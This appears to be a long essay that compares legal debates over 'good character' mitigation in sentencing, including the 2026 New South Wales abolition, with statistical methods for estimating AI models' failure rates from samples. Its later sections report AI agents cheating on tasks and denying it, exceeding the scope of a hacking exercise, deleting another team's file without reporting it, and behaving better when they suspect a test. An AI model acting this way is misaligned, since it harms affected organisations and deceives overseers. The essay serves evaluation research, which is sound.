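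Section 4C1.1 does not exclude offenders who planned their crimes. A clerk who forges slips for ten weeks gets the same two-level reduction as one who gives in to a ten-minute temptation, although significant planning ruled out a departure under section 5K2.20, the former aberrant-behavior guideline. An offender can therefore qualify under one provision and not the other. James Carey, whose fifteen months of check-kiting were too deliberate to be an aberration, would probably have qualified under section 4C1.1, and his range would have fallen from 12–18 months to 8–14 months. Amielia Booe, whose judge took nine levels off for an impulsive bank robbery, would probably have got no reduction under section 4C1.1 because she handed over a threatening note.

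So the fixed reduction has little to do with whether the crime was a lapse. It makes most sense as a response to lower risk. One advantage of such a simple rule is that two people with the same record and the same eligible crime get the same reduction, regardless of who writes character letters for them.

Judges often apply the reduction. In the 66,662 federal cases of fiscal year 2025, 24,607 people had zero points and 17,341 of them received the reduction, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Zero-Point Individuals*. About half of those who received it had committed immigration offences, 23 per cent drug trafficking, and 14 per cent fraud, theft or embezzlement.

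People with zero criminal history points who got the two-level reduction received an average sentence of 15 months, compared with 90 months for those who did not get it. Two levels are too few to explain that gap. The two groups had committed different crimes, and firearms offences, child pornography and sexual abuse made up 41 per cent of the cases without the reduction.

The evidence for lower risk also applies only partly to this population, because the 2004 and 2017 reoffending studies covered only US citizens, and 61 per cent of the people who received the reduction were not citizens. First offenders from other countries may well be low-risk too, but neither study measured this.

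A fixed reduction has not replaced discretion, either. In 21 per cent of the cases with the two-level reduction, the judge thought the sentence should be lower still and imposed a variance below the reduced range. These variances cut the sentence by 54 per cent on average, though some of them presumably rested on facts unrelated to the person's record.

### Some weight or none

Australian judges have no such number to start from. In *Ryan*, the trial judge accepted that the priest's character was otherwise unblemished but gave him no leniency for it, because people expect that of a priest. The High Court majority held that this was an error, because a judge could give good character very little weight but had to give it some.

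Justice Kirby, who was in the majority, said that leaving such facts out departed from basic principle. He also accepted that a judge might find "significant leniency" impossible when the crimes were grave enough and the need for deterrence strong enough. He and Justice Callinan objected specifically to the trial judge's reason because it would deny priests a benefit that every other offender could claim.

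Justices Gummow and Hayne would have allowed a court to give the priest's good character no weight. They thought his wrongs completely outweighed it, because he had abused many victims over several years and used the power of his position to do it.

In *WG v R* (2020), the New South Wales Court of Criminal Appeal came close to their view. The sentencing judge had found that a man who committed many serious child sexual assaults was otherwise of good character, but denied him "any degree of leniency" for it. The appeal court found no legal error, because the judge had considered the man's good character before deciding that it should carry no weight.

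The two decisions are hard to reconcile. The judge in *Ryan* had also considered the priest's good character before giving it no weight. Perhaps the decisions differ because one judge relied on the offender's occupation and the other on the gravity and length of the offending. The NSW Sentencing Council thought *WG* might also show how hard it is to separate taking a factor into account from giving it weight. As of July 2025, no later case had considered how *WG* applied *Ryan*.

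The disagreement may matter less in practice than it seems. Judges in New South Wales combine 22 listed aggravating factors, 14 mitigating ones and anything else relevant in an "instinctive synthesis", and they don't have to say how much each one contributed. An appeal court can correct a judge who says that good character counted for nothing, but if the judge gave it "some weight", the court can't tell whether that took six months off the sentence or a day. In another 2020 case, the Court of Criminal Appeal confirmed that there is "no formula or equation or percentage discount" for good character. The New Zealand first offender in the opening section could complain more easily, because she knew that the judge had allowed five per cent.

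Judges in New South Wales also can't let an offender's personal case, however strong, bring the sentence below what the seriousness of the crime requires.

The sentencing guidelines for England and Wales list good character as a mitigating factor but set no numerical discount for it. The Sentencing Council for England and Wales advises that good character is less likely to be relevant when the crime is very serious. Judges may also treat it as an aggravating factor if the offender used it to commit or hide the crime. The New South Wales Sentencing Council considered adopting this last rule but rejected it.

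### Circumstances in which a good record counts for little

Courts in New South Wales give good character less weight when the offence was repeated, carefully planned, an abuse of trust or serious. The clerk's case, described earlier, is an example. They also give it less weight for kinds of crime that people of good character often commit, and have applied this to drink driving, dangerous driving, child pornography, drug importation and white-collar crime.

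The US federal aberrant-behavior departure excluded some crimes outright, including any that caused death or serious injury. Under *Ryan*, an Australian judge treats such facts as reasons to reduce the discount.

Repetition, planning and the seriousness of the crime weaken the appeals to past restraint and human frailty that support a discount. Courts may also reduce the discount because a crime is common among people with good records, a reason that need not depend on the particular offender's conduct or character. A careful driver who drives home drunk once in thirty years may have as good a claim to have suffered a lapse as the clerk who saw an unattended account. Courts give her good record less weight mainly because they want to deter other drivers. If most drunk drivers have good records, a full discount would go to most of them, and the lower sentence would become the normal one.

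That is a sensible worry about deterrence, but it doesn't make her more blameworthy. If she deserves less blame because the act was unlike her, that remains true however many respectable people do the same thing. A court that withholds the discount here is putting deterrence ahead of von Hirsch's argument, and it would be clearer to say so.

For some of these crimes, courts also reason that the offender's good record helped them commit or conceal the crime. Customs officers, for example, may pay less attention to a drug courier with no convictions. The same can be true of domestic abuse. The English guidelines note that an abuser may behave differently in public and in private, and say that where there is a proven pattern of abuse, good conduct outside the home "should generally be of no relevance".

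Even if the clerk's theft was sudden and isolated, the abuse of trust would count against her. Under *Ryan*, the judge would still have to give her some reduction.

### The special rule of 2008

In New South Wales, a 2008 amendment that lawyers call the special rule limits the use of good character in sentencing for child sexual offences. A judge must not treat an offender's good character or lack of previous convictions as mitigating if it "was of assistance to the offender in the commission of the offence". The rule covers offences from sexual assault of a child to grooming and possession of child abuse material.

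The NSW Sentencing Council had recommended the change that year because it considered these crimes serious and common enough to justify special treatment. In 2017 a royal commission on institutional child sexual abuse recommended that the rest of Australia do the same. Every other state and territory except Western Australia passed or introduced such a law.

The rule works well for a case like *Ryan*, where parents trusted a man with their children because he was a priest, but badly for a father or an uncle. A court may find that he had access to the child because he was family, whatever his reputation, and let him keep the credit for his good character. The Grace Tame Foundation, which campaigns against child sexual abuse, told the Council that courts had found the rule inapplicable in most of the relevant published decisions. In more than half of those, the offender was a relative of the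 victim or a friend of the victim's family.

So a child abused at home could hear the court give the abuser credit for good character that it would have denied a priest or teacher. In May 2023, two survivors of child sexual abuse, Harrison James and Jarad Grice, launched a campaign called Your Reference Ain't Relevant. Their petition sought to remove the requirement that good character had assisted the crime before a court could disregard it. In April 2024, the Attorney General asked the Council to review the use of good character in sentencing for all offences.

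The reasoning behind the special rule is hard to confine to child sexual offences. The Council had acknowledged in 2008 that good character also helps people commit white-collar crimes and import drugs. If the rule covered theft, the clerk would lose all credit for good character, because employers don't give people they distrust access to customers' accounts. Nearly everyone else who steals from an employer would lose that credit for the same reason.

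### The majority's case for abolition

In 2025 the Council recommended abolishing good character as a mitigating factor for every offence. As a fallback, it recommended removing only the assistance requirement. The majority relied partly on arguments from the earlier sections: that good character is a vague idea, that it predicts conduct poorly, and that crediting good deeds amounts to moral book-keeping. It also gave three further arguments.

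The first was the harm to victims. Many told the Council that it was traumatic to hear someone in court describe the offender as a good person, and some felt the court was playing down the crime. Several said they had dropped a case or never pursued one partly because they expected to hear such evidence. The Council accepted that nobody had directly proved a link between character evidence and low reporting rates, or specifically studied its effect on victims of adult sexual offences. The testimony is still good evidence that the practice hurts some victims badly.

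This argument is much stronger for some crimes than for others. The submissions came mostly from people affected by sexual offences, homicide and domestic violence. A bank customer who has got his $4,000 back may be annoyed to hear that the clerk is kind to her neighbours, but hearing it is unlikely to traumatise him. The majority therefore has to rely mainly on its other arguments to justify abolition in the clerk's case.

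Another of these was unequal access. The Community Restorative Centre, which supports people leaving prison, said in its experience white, middle-class men benefit most. An intellectual disability service pointed out that its clients are less likely to have a job, so they may struggle to find people to write references. The NSW Aboriginal Women's Advisory Network argued that courts may take a reference from a mainstream organisation more seriously than one from an Aboriginal community-controlled body.

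The majority also thought judges would lose little through abolition. They could still consider a lack of convictions, a low risk of reoffending, good prospects of rehabilitation and the offender's background. Anything in a character reference that was relevant to one of these factors would remain admissible, and the majority didn't think the rest was worth keeping.

An earlier reform suggested that this might not happen automatically. In 2014 New South Wales barred judges from treating an offender's voluntary drunkenness as mitigating. Some judges still considered it when it was relevant to something else, such as whether the offender had planned the crime. In *Fisher v R* (2021), however, a majority of the Court of Criminal Appeal read the ban as excluding drunkenness from any reasoning that would reduce the sentence. The Council thought courts were unlikely to treat character evidence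 the same way, but it recommended an explicit provision to make sure they didn't.

### The two dissenters

In their dissent, Felicity Graham and Richard Wilson objected to removing good character as a mitigating factor for all offenders, but they accepted that it may deserve little or no weight in cases of continuing physical or sexual abuse. They also supported the Council's other fallback, a law allowing judges to give good character no weight, which would have settled the disagreement between *Ryan* and *WG*.

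Their main point, apart from the argument that an aberration is less blameworthy, was that judges sentence a whole person. Someone who has lived responsibly and then commits one offence may deserve leniency, and recognising this can encourage them to live responsibly again. They saw no evidence that courts had been giving unjustifiably lenient sentences for good character. If poorer defendants struggled to present evidence of good character, their proposed remedy was more legal aid and better training for judges.

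Their remedy would reduce inequality by helping defendants whose good qualities nobody had presented to the court. It would do less about the fact that some defendants' references impress judges more than others' do, though training might help with that too.

The dissenters argued that mitigation doesn't excuse a crime, and that judges can acknowledge a victim's suffering while also considering the offender's past. They also doubted that abolition would spare victims much, because a victim would still hear a letter about the offender's family and work if it remained admissible as evidence of rehabilitation.

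This seems to be the most serious problem for the majority, because its two promises conflict. Letting judges consider more of the evidence weakens the protection abolition gives victims, while excluding more of it hurts the offender. The majority can reply that many victims objected to the words themselves, and that a judge who finds "good prospects of rehabilitation" has not called the offender a good person. That difference is real, but it is a smaller change than the word "abolition" suggests.

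The dissenters also predicted years of litigation and unforeseen consequences. One possible consequence concerned women who are the main victims of domestic violence but are found guilty of an offence after fighting back. Two organisations that work on domestic and sexual violence told the Council that these women might need to rely on their good character to avoid a conviction or get a lenient order. The majority answered that they could still rely on a clean record, duress and provocation. Wirringa Baiya, an Aboriginal women's legal centre, thought it more useful for a court to understand such a woman's life, trauma and disadvantage than to hear about her good character.

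### What New South Wales enacted in 2026

The government adopted the majority's view, but it took two attempts. In February it introduced the *Crimes (Sentencing Procedure) Amendment (Good Character at Sentencing) Bill 2026* (NSW Parliament, 2026) to abolish good-character mitigation for all offences. The upper house limited the change to sexual offences. Courts would have kept good character as a factor for other offences, with discretion over whether to give it weight (NSW Department of Communities and Justice, 2026). That was close to what the dissenters had supported. In *‘Good’ character removed as a consideration in sentencing for sexual offences* (2026), the Greens defended the compromise as a protection for domestic violence victims who had retaliated against their abusers.

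Parliament passed the narrower version on 12 May 2026. The next day the government introduced a second bill to cover all offences. The Attorney General, Michael Daley, argued that different rules for different crimes would make sentencing inconsistent and needlessly complex, and that good character should not help people who had committed murder, domestic violence or serious road crimes. The Liberal and National parties dropped their opposition. The second bill, NSW Parliament's *Crimes (Sentencing Procedure) Amendment (Good Character) Bill 2026* (2026), passed the upper house on 4 June, and assent was reported on 23 June.

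A parliamentary committee that checks bills for their effect on rights described the second bill shortly before it passed. As the Legislation Review Committee's *Legislation Review Digest* (2026) explains, the bill does three things:

1. It abolishes the common law principle that good character can mitigate a sentence, so judges can't fall back on *Ryan*.
2. It forbids judges to consider evidence that a party offers solely to establish good character.
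3. It allows them to consider the same evidence if a party offers it for another purpose or factor in sentencing. This is the safeguard that the Council wanted after *Fisher*.

Suppose the clerk is sentenced under the new law. Her lawyer can still rely on her lack of convictions and a job offer, but not on a letter that merely calls her honest and generous. The youth club is a borderline case. It can't count as a good deed, but her lawyer could present it as evidence of strong ties to law-abiding people, which are relevant to her prospects of rehabilitation. Lawyers will presumably redescribe much character evidence in this way, and judges will have to decide when the new description is accurate.

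Her lawyer can also still argue that the theft was sudden and unplanned. The Council had pointed out that abolition would not stop judges from considering all the circumstances when they assess an offender's blame. But she loses the help of witnesses who testify only that she is a good woman. Von Hirsch would not have objected much, since he also wanted courts to ignore reputation and good works.

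The Council had recommended repealing the special rule altogether, but the February bill only removed good character from it. The bill kept the part about previous convictions, so a child sex offender whose clean record helped him commit the crime still couldn't use that record in mitigation. The committee found that the second bill substantially replicated the first.

The change will apply to anyone sentenced after it commences, even for an earlier crime. The Act commences on a date the government proclaims, which gives officials time to train judges and revise their guidebooks. AC Law Group's *NSW has introduced reforms to the ‘good character’ as a sentencing factor*, a law firm's note written after Parliament passed the reforms, reported that they had not yet commenced. Until they do, judges still apply the old law. The February bill required the government to review the effects after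 two years, including in domestic and family violence cases.

### The rest of Australia and Northern Ireland

New South Wales can change the law only for its own offences. The federal sentencing statute lists "character" as a factor, and judges have consistently read that to include good character. So after the change, someone convicted of federal tax fraud in Sydney could still offer evidence of good character, while the clerk, convicted of a state crime, could not.

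Other states have not gone as far. Queensland's sentencing council recommended in 2024 that courts be able to give good character no weight, but only if the evidence for it consisted of references or the offender's standing and contributions to the community. In mid-2025, the Queensland Parliament was considering a bill that would do this for sexual offences only. The NSW Sentencing Council thought this too narrow, because judges would still have to give weight to good character supported by a psychologist's report, however serious the crime.

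Tasmania is considering a middle course. The Tasmanian Government (2026) announced in September that the lower house had passed a bill to stop good character references from reducing the sentence of an adult convicted of a "serious offence". The bill would also apply when a court decides whether to record a conviction. According to the Parliament of Tasmania's *Fact sheet Sentencing Amendment Good Character Bill 2026* (2026), it would take effect on Royal Assent, without the delay in New South Wales, and cover crimes committed before that date.

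In October 2026, Northern Ireland's Department of Justice opened a consultation on good character references at sentencing. The options reported in 4ni's *Justice Department Launches Consultation On Good Character References At Sentencing* (2026) include keeping the present law, requiring people to give references by affidavit, and restricting when references can reduce a sentence. Naomi Long, the justice minister, said she was concerned about inequality between defendants and complainants, particularly in sexual cases. Responses were due by 3 December.

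An affidavit is a sworn statement, so the second option would give referees a strong reason not to lie. But the defence would still choose the referees.

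## Establishing a model's record from samples

The coding agent's operator has a log of all 10,000 tasks, a more complete record than any court has of the clerk, so the agent doesn't need character references. But to call the agent usually well-behaved, someone has to turn the log into a failure rate, which is the share of samples, over a stated set of tasks, in which the model misbehaves in a stated way. How informative that rate is depends on which model produced the samples, how many samples there are, and how closely the tasks resemble the ones the agent will get next.

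### Which model the log describes

A record should cover only one model version, because a new version can behave quite differently from the old one. Suppose the supplier switched versions after the first 8,000 tasks, and the new version made the deletion. Those 8,000 tasks then belong to the old version's record, and the new version has failed once in 2,000 tasks, which is five times the rate for the whole log.

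Product names don't reliably identify the model that produced a sample. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model. Fable, which is widely available, has stricter safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. When those safeguards block a request, Anthropic serves an answer from a different model, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. A log labelled "Fable 5.2" may therefore contain answers that Fable did not write. Someone judging the underlying model should exclude those answers, but an operator studying how the product behaves can include them.

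### What a run of good tasks can rule out

Suppose a tester gives a model 3,000 tasks and it fails none of them. Its failure rate might be zero or just low. If the model fails each task independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n tasks is (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance of no failures in 3,000 tasks is 0.999^3000, or about 5 per cent. A higher rate would make that result even less likely, so 0.1 per cent is roughly the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate. When there are no failures, dividing three by the number of tasks approximates this bound.

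The bound means only that testers who use this method will set their bound too low at most 5 per cent of the time. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below 0.1 per cent, because that chance also depends on what we had reason to believe about the model before the test.

The agent has failed once in 10,000 tasks, so its failure rate has a lower bound as well as an upper one. The two-sided 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.025 to 5.6 failures per 10,000 tasks, a factor of about 220. If the true rate were at the bottom of that range, the chance of seeing any failure in 10,000 tasks would be only 2.5 per cent, and if it were at the top, the chance of seeing one or none would be the same.

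Rates this small are easier to picture as daily failures by a model that handles a million tasks a day.

| Record | 95 per cent bounds, per 10,000 tasks | Expected failures a day |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 3,000 | Up to 10 | Up to 1,000 |
| No failures in 10,000 | Up to 3 | Up to 300 |
| One failure in 10,000 | 0.025 to 5.6 | 2.5 to 560 |
| No failures in 3 million | Up to 0.01 | Up to 1 |

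So the agent's log is consistent with a model that deletes data anywhere from a few times to hundreds of times a day across all its users. A company that runs 10,000 tasks a year may be able to tolerate that uncertainty, but the model's developer probably can't.

The calculation assumes that the tasks were independent. If the 3,000 trials were 30 different tasks run 100 times each, and the model either always or never fails a given task, the tester has learned about only 30 tasks. The upper bound rises from 0.1 per cent to nearly 10 per cent.

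It also assumes that nobody picked the log because of the failure in it, but here somebody did. Suppose the true rate is one deletion per 100,000 tasks, and a thousand companies each run 10,000 tasks. About 95 of them see at least one deletion, and each of those calculates a rate at least ten times the true one. The other 905 have no reason to look. The developer can correct for this by pooling the logs of all thousand companies.

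The assumption most likely to fail is that the test tasks resemble the real ones. Three thousand spreadsheet tasks without misconduct do not establish an upper limit on how often a model will misbehave with a live database. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a report on a hacking exercise it gave Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off.

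The 95 per cent interval for that result is about 10 to 36 per cent, but it covers only that exercise under those conditions. It would be misleading to infer that Mythos 5 will misbehave in a fifth of all spreadsheet tasks, and just as misleading to add a thousand spreadsheet tasks without misbehaviour to the 43 runs and report a failure rate below 1 per cent.

### Forecasting the worst prompts

An average also doesn't show how failures are spread across prompts. Suppose 1,000 prompts have each produced one safe answer. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the bad behavior when run once. Although the 1,000 results are identical, these probabilities may range from one in a billion to one in fifty. The riskiest prompts in the test are a clue to how the model might respond to even riskier prompts that haven't been tested.

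Jones and colleagues turned this clue into a forecast:

1. They estimate the elicitation probability of every prompt in a test set and keep the ten highest.
2. They convert each of these probabilities, p, into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. They plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods, predicts a nearly straight line for one common family of distributions, and the researchers assume that the scores belong to it.
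4. They fit the line and extend it. The growth from the top 1 per cent of prompts to the top 0.1 per cent gives an estimate for the top 0.001 per cent, roughly the worst prompt in 100,000.

The researchers mainly tested this on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with what happened on 10,000 to 90,000. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the settings in which they forecast the single worst prompt, 72 per cent of the forecasts were that close. The average error in those settings was a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off.

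A tenfold margin in either direction is wide, but a plain count is less useful. Nine hundred clean answers put an upper bound of about one in 300 on the average rate but give no estimate for the worst prompt. The method also underestimated the risk, the more dangerous mistake, only 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole test set.

Another of their experiments is closer to the coding agent's case. They gave a model from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, up to 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer writes for an application. The model then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to gain power, avoid a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The researchers forecast the highest probability, across prompts, that the model would choose that option, and their forecasts were off by 0.05 on average.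 When no prompt in the test set had made the bad option more likely than the good one, they were off by 0.14. Choosing an option in a questionnaire is different from deleting a database, and the researchers accept that their results may not carry over to open-ended tasks.

Failures can also accumulate when no single prompt is especially likely to elicit one. If each of n prompts runs once, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities. With 100,000 prompts, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent.

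Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test. They think their forecasts could be extended to billions of prompts, but generating that many to check would cost too much. They also drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same source. Real users find new uses for a model, and people who want to misuse it change their prompts when the old ones fail, so a forecast that is accurate in the experiment could still be much too low in practice.

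### Outputs that appear once in 10,000 draws

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) examines how rare a bad output can be and still turn up. The researchers sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five fairly small open-weight models whose developers had trained them to be safe. None of the requests included a jailbreak, a trick meant to get around a model's refusals. The researchers first collected one answer to each request with the randomness turned off, then drew 10,000 random answers to each. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

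| Model | Requests with a harmful answer: one answer each | Requests with a harmful answer: 10,000 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A tester who asked each question once would have rated Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as equally safe. For some requests, a harmful answer appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. This fits the bounds, because even 10,000 harmless answers are consistent with a rate of three harmful answers in 10,000.

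These results depend a lot on the judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would put about 63 per cent of the requests in the right-hand column. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge made such errors less often than that, at least with Olmo's answers.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard way of estimating rare events. They altered the model's internal activity to make a version that gives harmful answers more often, and drew samples from that version. They then corrected for the alteration by weighting each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the altered one. If the altered model is 100 times more likely to give a certain answer, that answer counts for one hundredth. In symbols, with k samples x drawn from the altered model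 q, the estimate for the original model p is

(1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x),

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise.

The method matched the estimates from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The researchers could measure a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so the coding agent's operator could not use it on a model reached only over the internet. Someone would also have to adapt the method to tasks that involve thousands of draws and a real computer.

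Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Even a precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the risk of a product whose users phrase requests differently. Estimates for a whole set of prompts were more useful, predicting both the average and worst risk on prompts the researchers had held back.

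A model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, will produce one harmful output a day on average. If the queries are independent, about 37 per cent of days will pass without one, so a developer who watched for a single day could conclude that the problem did not exist.

### Failures that nobody counted

All these calculations depend on an accurate count of failures. A log with no recorded failures may still contain some that nobody noticed, just as a clerk with no convictions may still have offended.

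In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had got into other organisations' systems without permission, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

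That is a much better search, so the absence of a fifth case is good evidence. It is a little awkward that a Claude model reviewed the conduct of other Claude models, though it is hard to see who else could read 9.2 million transcripts. The incident rate should be measured among tasks where the model had the opportunity to offend, as with the clerk and her unchecked accounts. Dividing the four incidents by all 481 million transcripts makes the record look better than it may be, because the scan did not escalate some 472 million of them, and a model that can't reach the internet has no chance to break into anybody's systems.

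The amount of cheating an audit finds can depend heavily on its method. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, cites two earlier audits involving Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. One found cheating in 0.3 per cent of the logs, and the other in 3.4 per cent of the successful attempts. Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 tasks with three different prompts and audited each of the 1,518 attempts. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1 per cent of the successes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution.

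The three audits covered different models and counted different things, so they don't show that cheating rose a hundredfold. Even within the Dreadnode study, the rate depends on the denominator. The models passed 41.5 per cent of the time and passed honestly 26.1 per cent of the time, so they cheated successfully in about 15 per cent of all attempts, or about 37 per cent of passes. The harshest warning against cheating cut the models' overall tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, although it made four of them cheat more. Reports of a model's failure rate should therefore include the prompt used to measure it.

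Models need to be audited because they may not admit to misconduct when asked. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI tested five frontier models on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

### Models that suspect a test

Auditors sometimes arrive at a bank without warning, because a clerk who expects them may be more careful that week. Testers find it increasingly hard to examine AI models without the models detecting the test.

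The UK's AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on December 2, 2026. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of the runs in one pre-release test. The figure doesn't show that the model believed it was under evaluation, or that it acted differently as a result of considering the possibility.

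Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's belief that it is being tested affects its choices. In its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the judge concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and had let this shape a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites these figures from Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, and objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection seems fair, since a tester would need that estimate to correct the model's record for this effect.

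One small experiment suggests that the correction could be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. When the prompt also stated that the environment was part of a test of agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same addition made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57 and 53 per cent.

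The author calls the work very tentative, and it used a single environment. But if the effect holds elsewhere, test results could understate a model's ordinary rate of cheating by a factor of five. More testing of the same kind wouldn't correct this. A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error, so it narrows with more samples even if they are all biased in the same direction.

This evidence makes logs of real work more valuable than test results, because a customer's ordinary tasks give the model less reason to suspect a test. The 9,999 tasks that the coding agent did well were all real work, which counts in its favor. The evidence doesn't prove that Mythos 5.2 is dangerous. Anthropic still rates the risk from misalignment as low, and the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

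Real situations can look like tests, however. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. A model that wrongly believes nothing is at stake may do things it would otherwise avoid.

### Good conduct alone and in company

The agent in the log worked alone. Companies increasingly run agents in teams, where one agent can see what the others do, and an agent that behaves well when working alone may not behave well in a team.

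Suppose a tester gives an agent 3,000 tasks to do by itself, and it never cheats. The agent then joins a team in which another agent fakes a result and gets it accepted. The faked result is now part of the text the first agent reads, so it can change what that agent does next. We can't tell from the 3,000 clean tasks whether the agent will ignore the cheat or copy it, because none of them included a teammate's successful cheat.

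The clean record would still be accurate, but only for the agent working alone. Similarly, if none of the clerk's colleagues ever stole in front of her, her twenty honest years don't show how she would act around colleagues who did.

If agents copied each other's cheating, the average rate could rise sharply. Suppose a team has 100 agents, each of which cheats unprompted once in 10,000 tasks, and each of those cheats leads the other 99 agents to cheat once. The average rate per agent is then 100 in 10,000, but testing agents individually would still give a rate of 1 in 10,000.

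Copying would also undermine the calculation of expected failures. If one agent's cheating makes the others more likely to cheat, failures are no longer independent and will tend to come in clusters. A team might work for weeks without a problem and then produce dozens in an afternoon. If agents will work together, testers should therefore run trials on whole teams, and 3,000 independent trials would require 3,000 teams.

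### How widely cheating rates differ

It is unsafe to skip much of this work by assuming that a new model from a major developer behaves about as well as the others, as a public comparison of cheating rates shows. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety-testing company launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheat as agents in 25 scenarios. Gray Swan averages the share of runs with cheating across the scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. The table also includes rates from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

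| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Knowing the developer isn't enough to predict a model's rate, since Google DeepMind's three models in the table range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent.

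Some of what Gray Swan counts as cheating resembles the coding agent's accident. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

Gray Swan calls the tasks ordinary, but its researchers wrote them to test for cheating, so an operator should not expect the same percentages in its own logs. Fable 5.2's rate here is also well below the 34 per cent it reached in peralice's single environment, which is another reason to report every rate with the tasks used to measure it.

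Lower rates take more testing to rule out in a new model. A model that cheated as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash would have less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through five independent runs without cheating, so five clean runs are enough to rule out a rate that high. At 95 per cent confidence, ruling out a rate of 4.1 per cent takes about 72 clean runs, ruling out 0.8 per cent takes about 370, and ruling out one failure in 10,000 tasks, the rate in the coding agent's log, takes about 30,000.

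## Deciding whether a model's bad output was an aberration

Deletions are rare in the coding agent's log, but the log isn't enough to tell whether this one was an aberration or something the model normally does, but rarely. A judge has to settle that question about the clerk from one theft and what is known of the rest of her life, whereas the agent's operator can put the same model back in the same situation and see what it does.

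### Rerunning the failed task

Either of the two kinds of model described earlier could have produced the agent's log. Model A has a one-in-10,000 chance of deleting data on every task, while model B always deletes it on one task in 10,000 and never on the rest.

If an investigator reruns the failed task 100 times, model A has about a 1 per cent chance (1 − 0.9999^100) of deleting data again, while model B deletes it every time.

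A single rerun would nearly settle whether the model is A or B. A second deletion is 10,000 times more likely from model B than from model A, and a run without a deletion rules out model B. The other 99 runs are useful because a real model's deletion rate can fall anywhere between those two. If 30 of the 100 runs end in a deletion, giving this model the task is plainly dangerous, but a different run would usually not have harmed the customer.

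At 95 per cent confidence, a hundred clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 3 per cent. That is 300 times model A's rate, so the clean runs don't prove that a model is like A, either. The investigator should also leave the original deletion out of the count, because it is the reason this task was picked.

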